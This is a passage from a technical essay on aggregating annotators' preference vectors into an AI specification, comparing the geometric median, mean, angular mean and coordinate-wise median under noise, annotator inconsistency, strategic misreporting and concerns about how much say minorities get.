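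Errors in each person's fitted vector can also move the geometric median a long way, even if they average out to zero and so cancel in the mean. In the earlier example of two camps 10 units apart, with 51% and 49% of the annotators, the geometric median was the larger camp's vector. The table shows how far it moves towards the smaller camp, in a large population, when each of 24 fitted weights has an independent, symmetric error.

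| Standard deviation of the error in each weight | Geometric median's distance from the larger camp's vector | Mean's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

The geometric median exactly matches the position of the larger camp only if its members' vectors all coincide. Errors scatter those vectors, so near the camp's centre the pulls towards them no longer all point the same way. With enough noise, the geometric median almost coincides with the mean. Some people may prefer that result, but asking everyone more questions would move the specification towards the majority even though nobody's values had changed.

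Noise can also affect which group's preferences prevail. If two camps are the same size and developers measure one of them exactly, while each weight in the other has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the geometric median is exactly the first camp's vector, because the second camp's arrows point in scattered directions and partly cancel out. The mean would be halfway between the two camps. The second camp would lose under the geometric median even with 52% of the annotators. This could happen to people who answered fewer questions, or whose concerns the chosen features describe poorly.

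Lopsided errors can also distort the median, even when they average zero. If everyone's true weight on caution is 2, but the fitting software reports 1 for three quarters of them and 5 for the rest, the mean is still 2 but the median is 1. When a minority answers carelessly on a scale with a maximum, the mean can be distorted instead. If everyone would rate an answer 100 out of 100, but a fifth of them choose a number at random, the mean falls to about 90 and the median stays at 100.

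El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the mean and the geometric median coincide when the reports are symmetric around a point, and that they never differ by more than the square root of the total variance. For 24 features, each with variance 1, that limit is 4.9, so it offers little reassurance. Developers can compute both and compare them. A large difference indicates that the reports are lopsided, but the cause could be either noise or a real division of opinion.

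Fitting each annotator's vector as a draw from a common distribution reduces the scatter, because it pulls poorly measured vectors towards the group average. But if an annotator in a minority gave few answers, it also makes their vector look more like the majority's.

### How inconsistent annotators are

Annotators' answers can contain large errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the scores each person gave to pairs of very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

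One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. Across the three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs are few for a general estimate, and a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent.

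Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from PluriHarms alone and is based on a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variance of each person's ratings within a theme with the variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. If the ratio of the two variances is near 1, the person rated prompts on the same theme no more alike than unrelated prompts.

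They then split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated panels of five, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different majority label for 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. A comparison with panels from a randomly chosen half would help show how much of the change comes from inconsistency.

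The less consistent half also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. If inconsistency is mostly noise, the noise skews ratings downward, and adding annotators would not cancel it out. But the measure may partly reflect a difference in views. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who rates a question about prevention at 5 and a request for methods at 95 counts as inconsistent, although the second person may have read more carefully. Filtering on this ratio could therefore make the result stricter by removing people who draw distinctions within a theme.

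### Telling error from dissent

Robust estimators similarly have difficulty distinguishing sincere but unusual preferences from bad data, because both can lie far from the median. In Weiszfeld's formula, a report ten times as far from the median as another gets a tenth of the weight, whatever the reason for its distance. For example, ten of 100 annotators might rely on frank medical information and want far fewer warnings than the other 90. Their vectors would lie close together and far from the rest. A faulty script could produce the same ten vectors, and the geometric median would not change.

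Filtering is riskier for such a group because it flags reports that agree with one another and differ from the rest in a single direction. A sincere minority fits that description better than careless annotators, whose errors tend to scatter. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that real annotators' safety labels vary with combinations of demographic traits, and that existing aggregation methods erase these differences.

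Developers therefore need more than the distance between people to tell error from dissent. Where annotators apply a written rule, developers can check the labels against it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators who put conversations under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm instead of non-violent crime. Others flagged death threats with no identifiable target without applying the definition they had been given. These are mistakes, even if most annotators make them. But when developers ask people for their own values, there is no such rule, and the best evidence is each person's other answers.

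The simplest check is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per person. They estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost.

Repeating only a few questions does not reliably separate random clickers from sincere annotators. Someone who clicks at random between two options gives the same answer again half the time, while a sincere annotator who picks their preferred option 90% of the time does so 82% of the time. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 14 matching answers, about 6% of random clickers pass and 5% of sincere annotators fail. With five repeats and a pass mark of four, 19% of random clickers pass and 22% of sincere annotators fail. A Moral Machine session had only 13 dilemmas, too few to include 20 repeats.

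The repeated questions should be ones where the person's answers suggest a clear preference, because even a sincere person may change their answer when they find two options almost equally good.

Developers can also test whether a person's answers are consistent by fitting a vector to half of them and predicting the other half. If the person clicked at random, the predictions will be no better than chance. An unusual but coherent set of values can be as predictable as a common one, so the test doesn't penalise people for being far from the others. However, a person may fail because the features or the linear score can't represent their values, so failing doesn't prove that they answered carelessly.

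Passing these tests doesn't prove that a report is sincere. Someone who reads the scale backwards can still answer consistently, and so can a script that always follows the same rule. A few questions with obvious answers can catch people who misread the scale and some of the scripts. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people can consistently apply different meanings of a word such as "helpful", which interviews reveal better than repeated questions do.

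Failing the tests doesn't prove carelessness either, because some people are sincerely undecided. Deleting their reports leaves the decision to people with firm views, who in PluriHarms may also have been stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves the trained reward model. If the budget allows, developers can ask inconsistent annotators more questions, which reduces the noise in their vectors while keeping them in the group.

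## Checking the result against strategic reports

An annotator can also answer carefully and consistently as if they held different views, which tests for careless answers would not catch. The median gives annotators no reason to do this when there is only one feature, but the geometric median sometimes does when there are two or more, even with only three annotators.

### A misreport that pays

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simple example, here with numbers added. The first annotator's true (humour, caution) weights are (0, 2) and the second's are (0, 0). The third likes jokes so much that their arrow points straight along the humour axis wherever the median is. The three arrows must be 120 degrees apart, so the median lies on a line that rises from (0, 0) at 60 degrees to the humour axis, and the first annotator's report determines where on that line it falls.

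| First annotator's report | Geometric median | Distance from their true vector |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), the truth | (0.577, 1) | 1.155 |
| (0, 3) | (0.866, 1.5) | 1.000 |
| (0, 4) | (1.155, 2) | 1.155 |
| (0, 5) | (1.443, 2.5) | 1.528 |

The point on the line nearest to the first annotator's true vector is (0.866, 1.5), and they can reach it by overstating their weight on caution by half. They get more caution in return for accepting a little more humour than they want. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain from misreporting as the result's distance from the true vector under an honest report, divided by its distance under a strategic one. Here that ratio is 2/√3, or about 1.15. A report of (0, 5) exaggerates too much and leaves the annotator worse off than an honest report would.

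### Why the gain has no upper limit

One annotator can move the median to any point where the others' arrows sum to a vector of length at most 1, by reporting that point. They can't move it anywhere else, because their own arrow has length 1 and can't cancel a longer one. How much they gain from misreporting depends on the shape of the set of points they can reach.

Suppose 10,000 other annotators form four equal camps at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), so they disagree far more about humour than about caution. Their geometric median is (0, 0), and the arrows from it towards the camps are nearly horizontal. A small step along the humour axis barely turns these arrows, so their combined pull barely changes. A step of the same size along the caution axis tilts all the arrows back towards (0, 0), which creates a much stronger pull back. One more annotator can therefore move the median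 by up to 0.10 on humour, but by only 0.001 on caution. The reachable set is an ellipse 100 times as wide as it is high.

If that annotator reports truthfully and their vector is outside the ellipse, the median lies at the point on the edge where their arrow offsets the others' combined pull. The best point for them is where the line to their true vector meets the edge at a right angle. These two points coincide on a circle, but on this ellipse the arrow can be as much as 79 degrees away from the perpendicular to the edge. A well-chosen misreport can then bring the median about five times closer to their true vector. With camps at −100 and 100 on humour, the factor is about 50. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this construction to prove their Theorem 1, which states that for any proposed limit on the gain, some configuration exceeds it.

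However, the proof relies on a particular target for the strategic voter that is already very close to the honest result. With V other voters, the distance is at most V^(−3/2), or a millionth of a unit for 10,000 voters. Getting five times closer makes no practical difference. In the four-camp example, one annotator's misreport can bring the median closer to their target by at most the width of the ellipse, about 0.2.

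### A bound for large groups

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove a positive result, which assumes that the other voters' vectors come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The bound depends on a matrix H, the curvature of the average distance at the geometric median, which describes how quickly the others' pull grows as a candidate moves away from the median. It is the average of (I − uuᵀ)/d over the annotators, where u is the arrow towards an annotator, d is the distance to them and I is the identity matrix. The skewness of H is

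SKEW(H) = max over x ≠ 0 of ‖x‖ ‖Hx‖ / (xᵀHx) − 1.

The fraction is one over the cosine of the angle between x and Hx, so the skewness is zero if H stretches all directions equally. With enough voters, the gain factor is very likely to be at most 1 + SKEW(H), plus an arbitrarily small margin.

The eigenvalues of H are its strengths along its principal directions. If Λ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that SKEW(H) is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and at most Λ − 1. They note that the lower bound is exact in two dimensions. It is also exact in any number of dimensions, by a standard result, the Kantorovich inequality, so the upper bound is looser than necessary.

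| Eigenvalue ratio Λ | Lower bound on skewness (exact) | Upper bound | Largest gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 4.05 | 99 | 5.05 |

A strategic annotator can cut their distance from the result by at most 20% when the ratio is 4, and by at most 80% when it is 100.

With many features, the ratio can be modest even when one feature is very divisive. Suppose 24 weights are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 for humour and 1 for each of the others. The ratio is about 1.8 and the largest gain factor is about 1.04. If the humour weights are instead split between −10 and 10, the ratio is about 5.4 and the factor about 1.38. The split is worse than a normal distribution with the same spread because there are no annotators near the middle on humour to resist a shift. Developers with many annotators can estimate H from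 the reports and calculate the ratio.

The theorem doesn't specify how many voters are enough. Its assumptions also exclude groups in which many people report the same vector, as they might with whole-number scores. The five-dimension requirement is a technical condition that helps ensure no voter's vector is so close to the median that the total distance has a kink there.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the role of skewness in a two-dimensional simulation. They drew 500,000 vectors from a normal distribution with variances c and 1/c, and added 5,000 strategic voters, about 1% of the total, who shared a target. They used a rule of thumb to choose a target they expected to be vulnerable, so other targets might allow larger gains. They then searched a grid for the best misreport. The gain from misreporting rose with c, as the theory predicts.

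### The pull towards the most divisive feature

Suppose an annotator with true weights of (5, 8.7) for humour and caution joins the four camps. An honest report moves the median from (0, 0) to about (0.05, 0.0009), which is 0.026 closer to their true weights. Reporting (5, 0.1) instead moves the median to about (0.10, 0.00002), which is 0.05 closer. The annotator disagrees with the median more about caution, but the same pull moves it 100 times as far on humour, so they do best to direct nearly all of their pull at humour.

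El-Mhamdi and colleagues fear a vicious cycle. If many annotators do this, the reports become even flatter, which gives the rest a stronger reason to do the same, until only the most polarised feature affects the vote. They infer this from the geometry of their proof, without modelling repeated rounds or observing real voters. Features that everyone agrees on are safe, because an annotator whose caution weight already matches the median's, for example, exerts no pull on that weight. Milder disagreements would disappear from the data.

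The proposed remedy, called the skewed geometric median, multiplies every vector by a matrix Σ, finds the geometric median, and converts the result back to the original scale. It aims to weaken every annotator's pull on polarised features and strengthen it on the others. The theory also covers annotators who care about some features more than others. Their loss is the length of S(z − t), where z is the result, t is the annotator's true vector and S is a matrix of importance weights. The possible gain from misreporting then depends on SKEW(S⁻¹H_ΣS⁻¹), where H_Σ is the curvature of the rescaled average distance. In the four-camp example, an annotator who cares three times as much about a gap in humour as about one in caution could gain by a factor of 15 under the ordinary geometric median, rather than 5 if both gaps mattered equally.

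The skewness is zero if H_Σ is proportional to S². (The printed theorem has S^(1/2), which conflicts with its own bound and the example that follows.) El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable Σ always exists, whether it is unique apart from scale, and how to compute it.

For an annotator who cares equally about all features, no suitable Σ exists in the four-camp example. With two features, the distance to a camp has no curvature along the line to that camp, whatever the scale, so the total distance stays nearly flat along the humour axis and the eigenvalue ratio can't fall below 100. With 24 features and two camps on humour, dividing the humour weights by 10 raises the ratio from 5.4 to about 100. Rescaling can still reduce a strategic annotator's absolute influence. In the four-camp example, dividing the humour weights by 10 reduces the furthest one person can move the median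 on humour from 0.10 to 0.003.

### The coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for an individual who wants the result to be close to their own vector. A report on humour affects only the humour median, so the argument for the median on a line applies to each feature separately. *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (Kim and Roush, 1984) shows that there are few alternatives in the plane. If people prefer nearer points, every strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats everyone alike takes a generalised median along each axis, for some choice of axes. A generalised median can include fixed ballots of the kind Moulin used on a line. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) extends the analysis to any number of dimensions for voters with separable preferences, meaning that what they want on one feature doesn't depend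 on the others.

Kim and Roush also prove that with three or more dimensions such a rule can't be efficient, meaning that it sometimes picks a point when everyone would prefer another. In the earlier example of three annotators who each want a different single value, the geometric median, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is closer to every annotator than the coordinate-wise median, (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.82 instead of 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider the coordinate-wise median unsuitable for dividing a budget, because its entries may not add up to the total.

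The same three annotators could all gain by agreeing to report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Sui and Boutilier (2015), in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, prove that there is no limit to how much closer groups can bring a coordinate-wise median to their preferred points by coordinating their reports, although in their example the gain is limited relative to the distance under honest reporting.

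A minority can also gain by trading votes. Suppose five annotators have the (humour, caution) weights (10, −1), (−1, 10), (0, 0), (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which give a coordinate-wise median of (0, 0). If the first reports a caution weight of 10 and the second reports a humour weight of 10, the median moves to (2, 2). This reduces the distance from each one's true weights to the median from 10.0 to 8.5. Neither could gain alone. If only the first misreported, the median would be (0, 2), which is 10.4 from the first annotator's true weights.

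Even for individuals, the guarantee covers only people who care about distance between vectors, and annotators may care more about the system's decisions. Suppose three annotators' weights for humour and caution are (3, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 0.5), and the system must choose between an answer that is one unit funnier and one that is one unit more cautious. The coordinate-wise median is (1, 2), which favours the cautious answer. The first annotator prefers the funnier one, and can get it by reporting a caution weight of 0, which changes the median to (1, 0.5). This median is further from their true vector, but the system now chooses the answer they want.

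### When only directions count

If developers divide each annotator's vector by its length, two-feature vectors become points on a circle. Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, study how groups choose a point on a network, such as a road system, when everyone prefers points nearer to their own. They prove that on a circle, such as meeting times around the clock, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof if every point must be a possible result. Under a dictatorial rule, the same person's favourite always wins.

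An annotator can manipulate the direction with the smallest sum of angles, the closest equivalent of the ordinary median, by misreporting their preference. Suppose three annotators' directions are at 0, 130 and 235 degrees. The sums of angles at these directions are 255, 235 and 230, so the result is 235 degrees, which is 105 degrees from the second annotator's preference. If that annotator reports 120 degrees instead of 130, the sums become 245 at 0 degrees, 235 at 120 and 240 at 235. The result moves to 120 degrees, which is 10 degrees from their true preference.

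Strategyproof rules are only slightly better on circles made of many separate points. Dokow, Feldman and colleagues show in *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles* that such rules are close to dictatorial, although everyone can affect the result. The problem disappears if developers know in advance that all directions lie on a limited arc, for example because nobody can give a negative weight to either feature. Such an arc has two ends, like a line, so the median angle is strategyproof for people who prefer directions nearer their own. With three or more features, the directions lie on a sphere, which Schummer and Vohra's theorem doesn't cover.

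### Strategic labellers in reinforcement learning

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who care about what the trained system does. Each labeller has a linear reward, defined by a vector, and answers comparisons as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but may answer as if their reward vector were different. The developers want the policy, or way of behaving, with the highest average reward across labellers.

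One strategic labeller can do great harm if the method maximises the sum of the rewards it infers. Suppose nine labellers have a weight of 1 on the first feature, and the tenth has a weight of 1 on the second. Answer A scores almost 1 on the first feature. Answer B scores 0.01 on the second feature and, on a third feature that nobody cares about, very slightly more than A scores on the first. Honest reports lead to A. If the method accepts vectors of length up to 9, the tenth labeller can report a weight of 9 on the third feature only, which gives B the higher total. Each of the nine then loses almost 1, while the tenth gains 0.01. A geometric median would stop this attack, because the nine identical vectors determine the result.

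Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. Their proof gives each answer its own feature, so that labellers can rank the answers in any order, as in an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof voting rules without randomness are dictatorships. Suppose ten labellers each get a reward of 1 from a different favourite, slightly less than 1 from a second choice that they all share, and almost nothing from any other answer. A dictator's favourite has a total reward of about 1, even if the dictator is chosen at random, while the shared second choice has almost 10.

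To avoid this result, they restrict the problem and propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. Fit a vector to each labeller's answers.
2. Draw a confidence region around each vector, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of answers n grows.
3. Collect every coordinate-wise median that can result from taking one vector from each region.
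4. Rate each policy by its lowest score under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

The main restriction is that the average feature levels that policies can achieve must form a box, so that the system can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature to its highest or lowest level, depending only on the sign of its combined weight. A labeller with a positive weight on caution wants the median weight to be positive. They have nothing to gain if it already is, and if it is negative, raising their reported weight doesn't change the median. Reporting honestly is therefore a best strategy when the method knows everyone's vector exactly.

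The guarantee is approximate when the vectors are fitted. The gain from misreporting is at most proportional to κ√((d + log(k/δ))/n), where d is the number of features, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and κ is large if the labeller's comparisons give little information about some of the policies the system could adopt. If κ stays the same, quadrupling the number of answers, n, halves the bound.

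The box is a strong assumption. It doesn't cover the case of the three annotators who had to choose between a funnier and a more cautious answer, because the system could not provide both. Many real answers involve such trade-offs.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the chosen policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and answers grow. Their proof relies on a lemma that the median of the labellers' weights approaches the mean as more labellers are added, but this is false when opinions are lopsided. If three quarters of labellers put a weight of −1 on a feature and the rest put 5 on it, the median is −1 and the mean is 0.5, however large the group. The method would then minimise the feature, although maximising it would give the highest total reward. Another term in their bound is proportional to k√(d/n). For 100 labellers (k) and 24 features (d), this falls below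 1 only when each labeller gives more than 240,000 answers (n), even before allowing for constants.

### Motive and knowledge

Whether annotators report strategically depends on who they are. A contractor paid by the task may have little interest in the final specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider activists, companies and politicians who want to influence systems that moderate or recommend content for large audiences. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, point to online ratings, where users may give extreme scores to move the average towards their own view. They propose charging labellers an amount that depends on their reports, designed so that labellers do best by reporting truthfully. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payment schemes are often impractical.

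An annotator also needs information to find the best misreport. In the three-person example, the best misreport depends on where the other two people are, and someone who exaggerates too much ends up worse off. Sui and Boutilier suggest that working out a good misreport may take more effort than the benefit justifies. Using real data about elections and facility locations, they found that manipulating median-like rules had only a small chance of success and brought small gains. Those rules choose each coordinate separately, so the finding may not apply to the geometric median.

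A crude strategy against the geometric median needs much less information. In the four-camp example, the annotator at (5, 8.7) gets nearly the whole benefit by reporting (5, 0), and only needs to know that humour is the issue that divides people. In ordinary comparisons, they can do this by always choosing the funnier answer if they want more humour. Hiding the other annotators' reports would not prevent this when the division is public knowledge.

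One person has little influence in a large group, but coordinated accounts can have much more. If 100 accounts join the 10,000 annotators in the four camps and all report the same vector, they can move the median's humour weight from 0 to about 5.3, more than halfway to one of the camps. They can move its caution weight by only about 0.1. Developers who collect judgements from the public therefore need to check that each account belongs to a different person, especially when the reports divide sharply along one feature.

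## Checking how much say minorities get

Annotators who answer carefully and honestly can still have no influence on the result if others outnumber them. Suppose 70% of the annotators share one vector and 30% share another, both of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. Because more than half of the annotators report the same vector, that vector is the geometric median. How much the minority loses depends on how often the two groups want different things.

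### From angles to disputed pairs

An annotator prefers option x to option y when the difference x − y points within 90 degrees of the annotator's vector, since the score gap is then positive. If the majority's vector lies at 0 degrees in a plane and the minority's at θ, the majority prefers x when the difference points between −90 and 90 degrees, and the minority prefers x when it points between θ − 90 and θ + 90. The groups disagree in two wedges, each θ degrees wide, which together take up 2θ of the circle's 360 degrees. If the differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on a share θ/180 of all pairs.

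Feffer, Heidari and Lipton prove this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. The result holds for any number of features, because only the part of the difference that lies in the plane of the two vectors affects either group's choice, and that part is also equally likely to point in any direction.

Two groups whose preferences are θ degrees apart disagree on θ/180 of all pairs, which is two thirds at 120 degrees. A specification that lies between them, φ degrees from the majority, sides with the minority against the majority on φ/180 of all pairs. The minority therefore gets its way on φ/θ of the disputed pairs.

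The mean is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.55, 0.26), which points 25.3 degrees away from the majority. The angular mean minimises 0.7φ² + 0.3(120 − φ)², which puts it at φ = 36 degrees from the majority. The table also includes the same calculation for groups 150 degrees apart.

| Angle between groups | Rule | Angle from majority | Disputed pairs the minority wins | Agreement with the minority on all pairs |
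|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | Geometric median | 0° | 0% | 33% |
| 120° | Mean | 25.3° | 21% | 47% |
| 120° | Angular mean | 36° | 30% | 53% |
| 150° | Geometric median | 0° | 0% | 17% |
| 150° | Mean | 18.8° | 13% | 27% |
| 150° | Angular mean | 45° | 30% | 42% |

Whether the geometric median treats the minority proportionally depends on which pairs are counted. It fails at every angle if a 30% group should win 30% of the pairs the two groups disagree on. If the result only has to agree with the minority on 30% of all pairs, the geometric median passes at 120 degrees, because the two groups already agree on a third of pairs. Beyond 126 degrees they agree on less than 30%, so the geometric median fails both tests at 150 degrees.

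The angular mean does better because it squares the angles. Without the squares, the total 0.7φ + 0.3(120 − φ) is smallest at φ = 0, where the result matches the majority's preference exactly. Choosing the specification with the fewest total disagreements also leaves the minority with no say.

In practice, errors in the fitted vectors move the geometric median towards the mean, so the minority would usually win somewhat more than 0% of the disputed pairs.

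### Averaging when groups report strategically

Feffer and colleagues studied the mean, which Noothigattu and colleagues had used for the Moral Machine data. Feffer and colleagues modelled two groups like these, assuming that everyone within a group has the same preferences, that the preference vectors have length 1 and that the options are evenly spread. They chose identical preferences to keep the analysis simple and expect the same problems in more varied groups.

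When annotators report their preferences honestly, the minority always wins less than its proportional share of disputed pairs, and the shortfall grows with the angle between the groups. Under the formula in the extended version of the paper, a 30% minority wins 28% of disputed pairs at 60 degrees, 26% at 90 degrees and 4% at 170 degrees.

Strategic reports can remove even that share, because whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the mean point exactly in the majority's true direction. In the 120-degree example, the minority does best to report 90 degrees, because an arrow at right angles to the result turns it the most. The majority responds by reporting −25.4 degrees. The sideways parts of the two reports, 0.3 × 1 and 0.7 × sin 25.4°, cancel out, so the mean points at 0 degrees and the minority gets no share.

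Neither group can gain by changing its report alone, so these reports are a pure-strategy equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed pair at any such equilibrium. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is 154.6 degrees for a 30% minority and 125.1 degrees for a 45% minority. At larger angles, at least one group can always gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if each member knows the groups' sizes and the direction of the result.

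They also consider the coordinate-wise median, which nobody in this model can manipulate. They say it "might be considered worse" than the mean, because the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The majority also wins every dispute under the geometric median here. Averaging therefore helps the minority only when reports are honest, since at equilibrium the mean gives the minority nothing either.

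The angular mean can also be manipulated. If the minority in the 120-degree example reports 170 degrees and the majority reports honestly, the result moves from 36 to 51 degrees, and the minority wins 42.5% of disputed pairs.

### Individual proportionality and the angular mean

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues look for a single vector that treats every group proportionally. Their requirement, called individual proportionality, is for a system that repeatedly receives a batch of options and ranks them. If a share α of the population has the same vector, the system's rankings must agree with that vector on at least a share α of all pairs of options, on average over many batches. Pairs on which everyone agrees count towards the total.

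They prove that the angular mean always meets this requirement when the options are evenly spread in all directions. They do this by showing that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180 degrees from the vector of a group with share α. With two groups, this follows from the calculation above, because the angular mean is (1 − α)θ from such a group and θ is at most 180 degrees.

With more groups, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the angular mean were further than that from some group's vector. Sliding it away from the group by α × 360 degrees, along the circle through both directions, takes it past the point opposite the group and leaves it closer to the group than it started, so the squared angle to this group falls. Other squared angles may rise, but the first-order effects of a small move cancel at a minimum, which limits the total rise. The proof shows that the fall is larger,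 so the starting point can't have been the angular mean.

No single vector can guarantee more than this. If two equal groups have opposite vectors, each group loses every pair the other wins, so they can't both win more than half.

The angular mean has no known formula, and the sum of squared angles can have local minima that are not the lowest point. Baharav and colleagues note that software usually starts from the mean and improves the direction in small steps. An approximate answer is usually good enough, because an error of 5 degrees lowers agreement with any annotator by at most 5/180, or 2.8 percentage points.

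The assumption about the options matters more. Suppose the majority's vector in the 120-degree example lies along the humour axis, and the system's options differ almost entirely in humour. The angular mean then favours the funnier option in nearly every pair, as the majority does, and the minority wins almost no disputes. Baharav and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds when each feature is a percentile and the features are independent. But such options are spread evenly over a square or a cube, so the differences between them point in some directions more often than others.

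Developers can often come closer to satisfying the assumption by scaling the vectors by the spread of the options before measuring the angles. If the features are normally distributed, this scaling satisfies the assumption exactly.

Nearly opposite groups create a different problem. If 70% of annotators have the vector (1, 0) and 30% have (−1, 0), nobody cares about the second feature, caution. The angular mean is 54 degrees from the majority, at either (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81), which are equally good. Caution therefore gets the largest weight, and the minority wins its 30% of disputes because caution often decides them. Small changes in the vectors can also reverse the sign of that weight. If the minority's direction moves from 179 to 181 degrees, the angular mean jumps from 53.7 to −53.7 degrees.

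### Comparisons on real preferences

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three datasets, two of them about allocating scarce goods:

- **Moral Machine:** 137 vectors with 24 features. Each vector represents a country with at least 1,000 responses, so disagreement within countries is invisible.
- **Kidney exchange:** 404 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features such as life expectancy and years on the waiting list.
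- **Food rescue:** 19 people chose which of two organisations should receive a food donation, based on seven features such as distance and the poverty rate of the people served.

The rules compared were the mean, the angular mean, the geometric median and two methods that rank each batch separately. In this comparison the geometric median had to have length 1, so it minimised the sum of the straight-line distances between points on a circle or sphere. Each rule's score is the worst-off annotator's agreement with the result, divided by the share that annotator is due, and a score of 1 is a pass.

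On the original data, every rule passed easily. The three rules that produce a fixed vector gave vectors within 1 degree of one another for the Moral Machine, within 5 for food rescue and within 6 for kidneys. The annotators' own vectors were fairly similar, with average angles between them of 21, 62 and 57 degrees respectively. On such data, the choice of rule hardly affects how well minorities do.

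To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only two features from each dataset, choosing the pair that made the angles between annotators vary most. The pairs were the weights on large women and male executives for the Moral Machine, on past alcoholism and criminal records for kidneys, and on the time since the last donation and the total received for food rescue. The table gives each rule's score for batches of ten options, with the worst-off annotator's share of agreement in brackets.

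| Rule | Moral Machine | Kidney exchange | Food rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 0.9 (0.7%) | 4.5 (1.1%) | 0.7 (3.7%) |
| Mean | 0.4 (0.3%) | 0.3 (0.1%) | 1.9 (10%) |
| Angular mean | 1.9 (1.4%) | 3.3 (0.8%) | 2.8 (15%) |
| Borda | 4.5 (3.3%) | 11 (2.7%) | 1.7 (9%) |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 30 (22%) | 76 (19%) | 5.7 (30%) |

The geometric median and the mean each fail on two of the three datasets, while the angular mean passes on all three. On the kidney data, the geometric median scores higher than the angular mean. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only a score of at least 1.

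This standard is easy to meet because each annotator counts as a separate group, so a participant in the kidney study is due agreement on only 1/404 of pairs, or 0.25%. The angular mean meets it even though the worst-off participant disagrees with it on 99% of pairs. With only two features, the annotators' vectors point all around the circle, and almost any fixed vector has someone nearly opposite. On the kidney data, the geometric median's worst-off participant is about 178.0 degrees away, compared with 178.5 for the angular mean, which is too small a difference to justify preferring one rule.

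Cutting the data to two features can also magnify noise. A country that cares little about either large women or male executives has two small weights, but dividing its vector by its length makes its preferences count as much as strong ones. With two features, the scaled vectors lie on a circle, and a geometric median restricted to length 1 always matches some annotator's direction, because the total distance has no minimum between two neighbouring annotators. The ordinary geometric median can lie inside the circle and might score differently.

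Baharav and colleagues ran a further test that gives better evidence about minorities. They drew random samples of annotators from each two-feature dataset and kept only those in which the angles between annotators had a standard deviation of at least 65 degrees. This selects for a few widely separated clusters. The scores of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in line with the number of annotators in the sample, while the scores of the mean, the geometric median and Borda stayed near 1 and often fell below it.

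The score is the worst-off annotator's agreement multiplied by the number of annotators. That agreement therefore holds steady if the score grows in proportion to the number of annotators, and shrinks towards zero as more people join if the score stays near 1. The geometric median therefore does badly where a minority most needs protection, which is in a large group split into separate camps.

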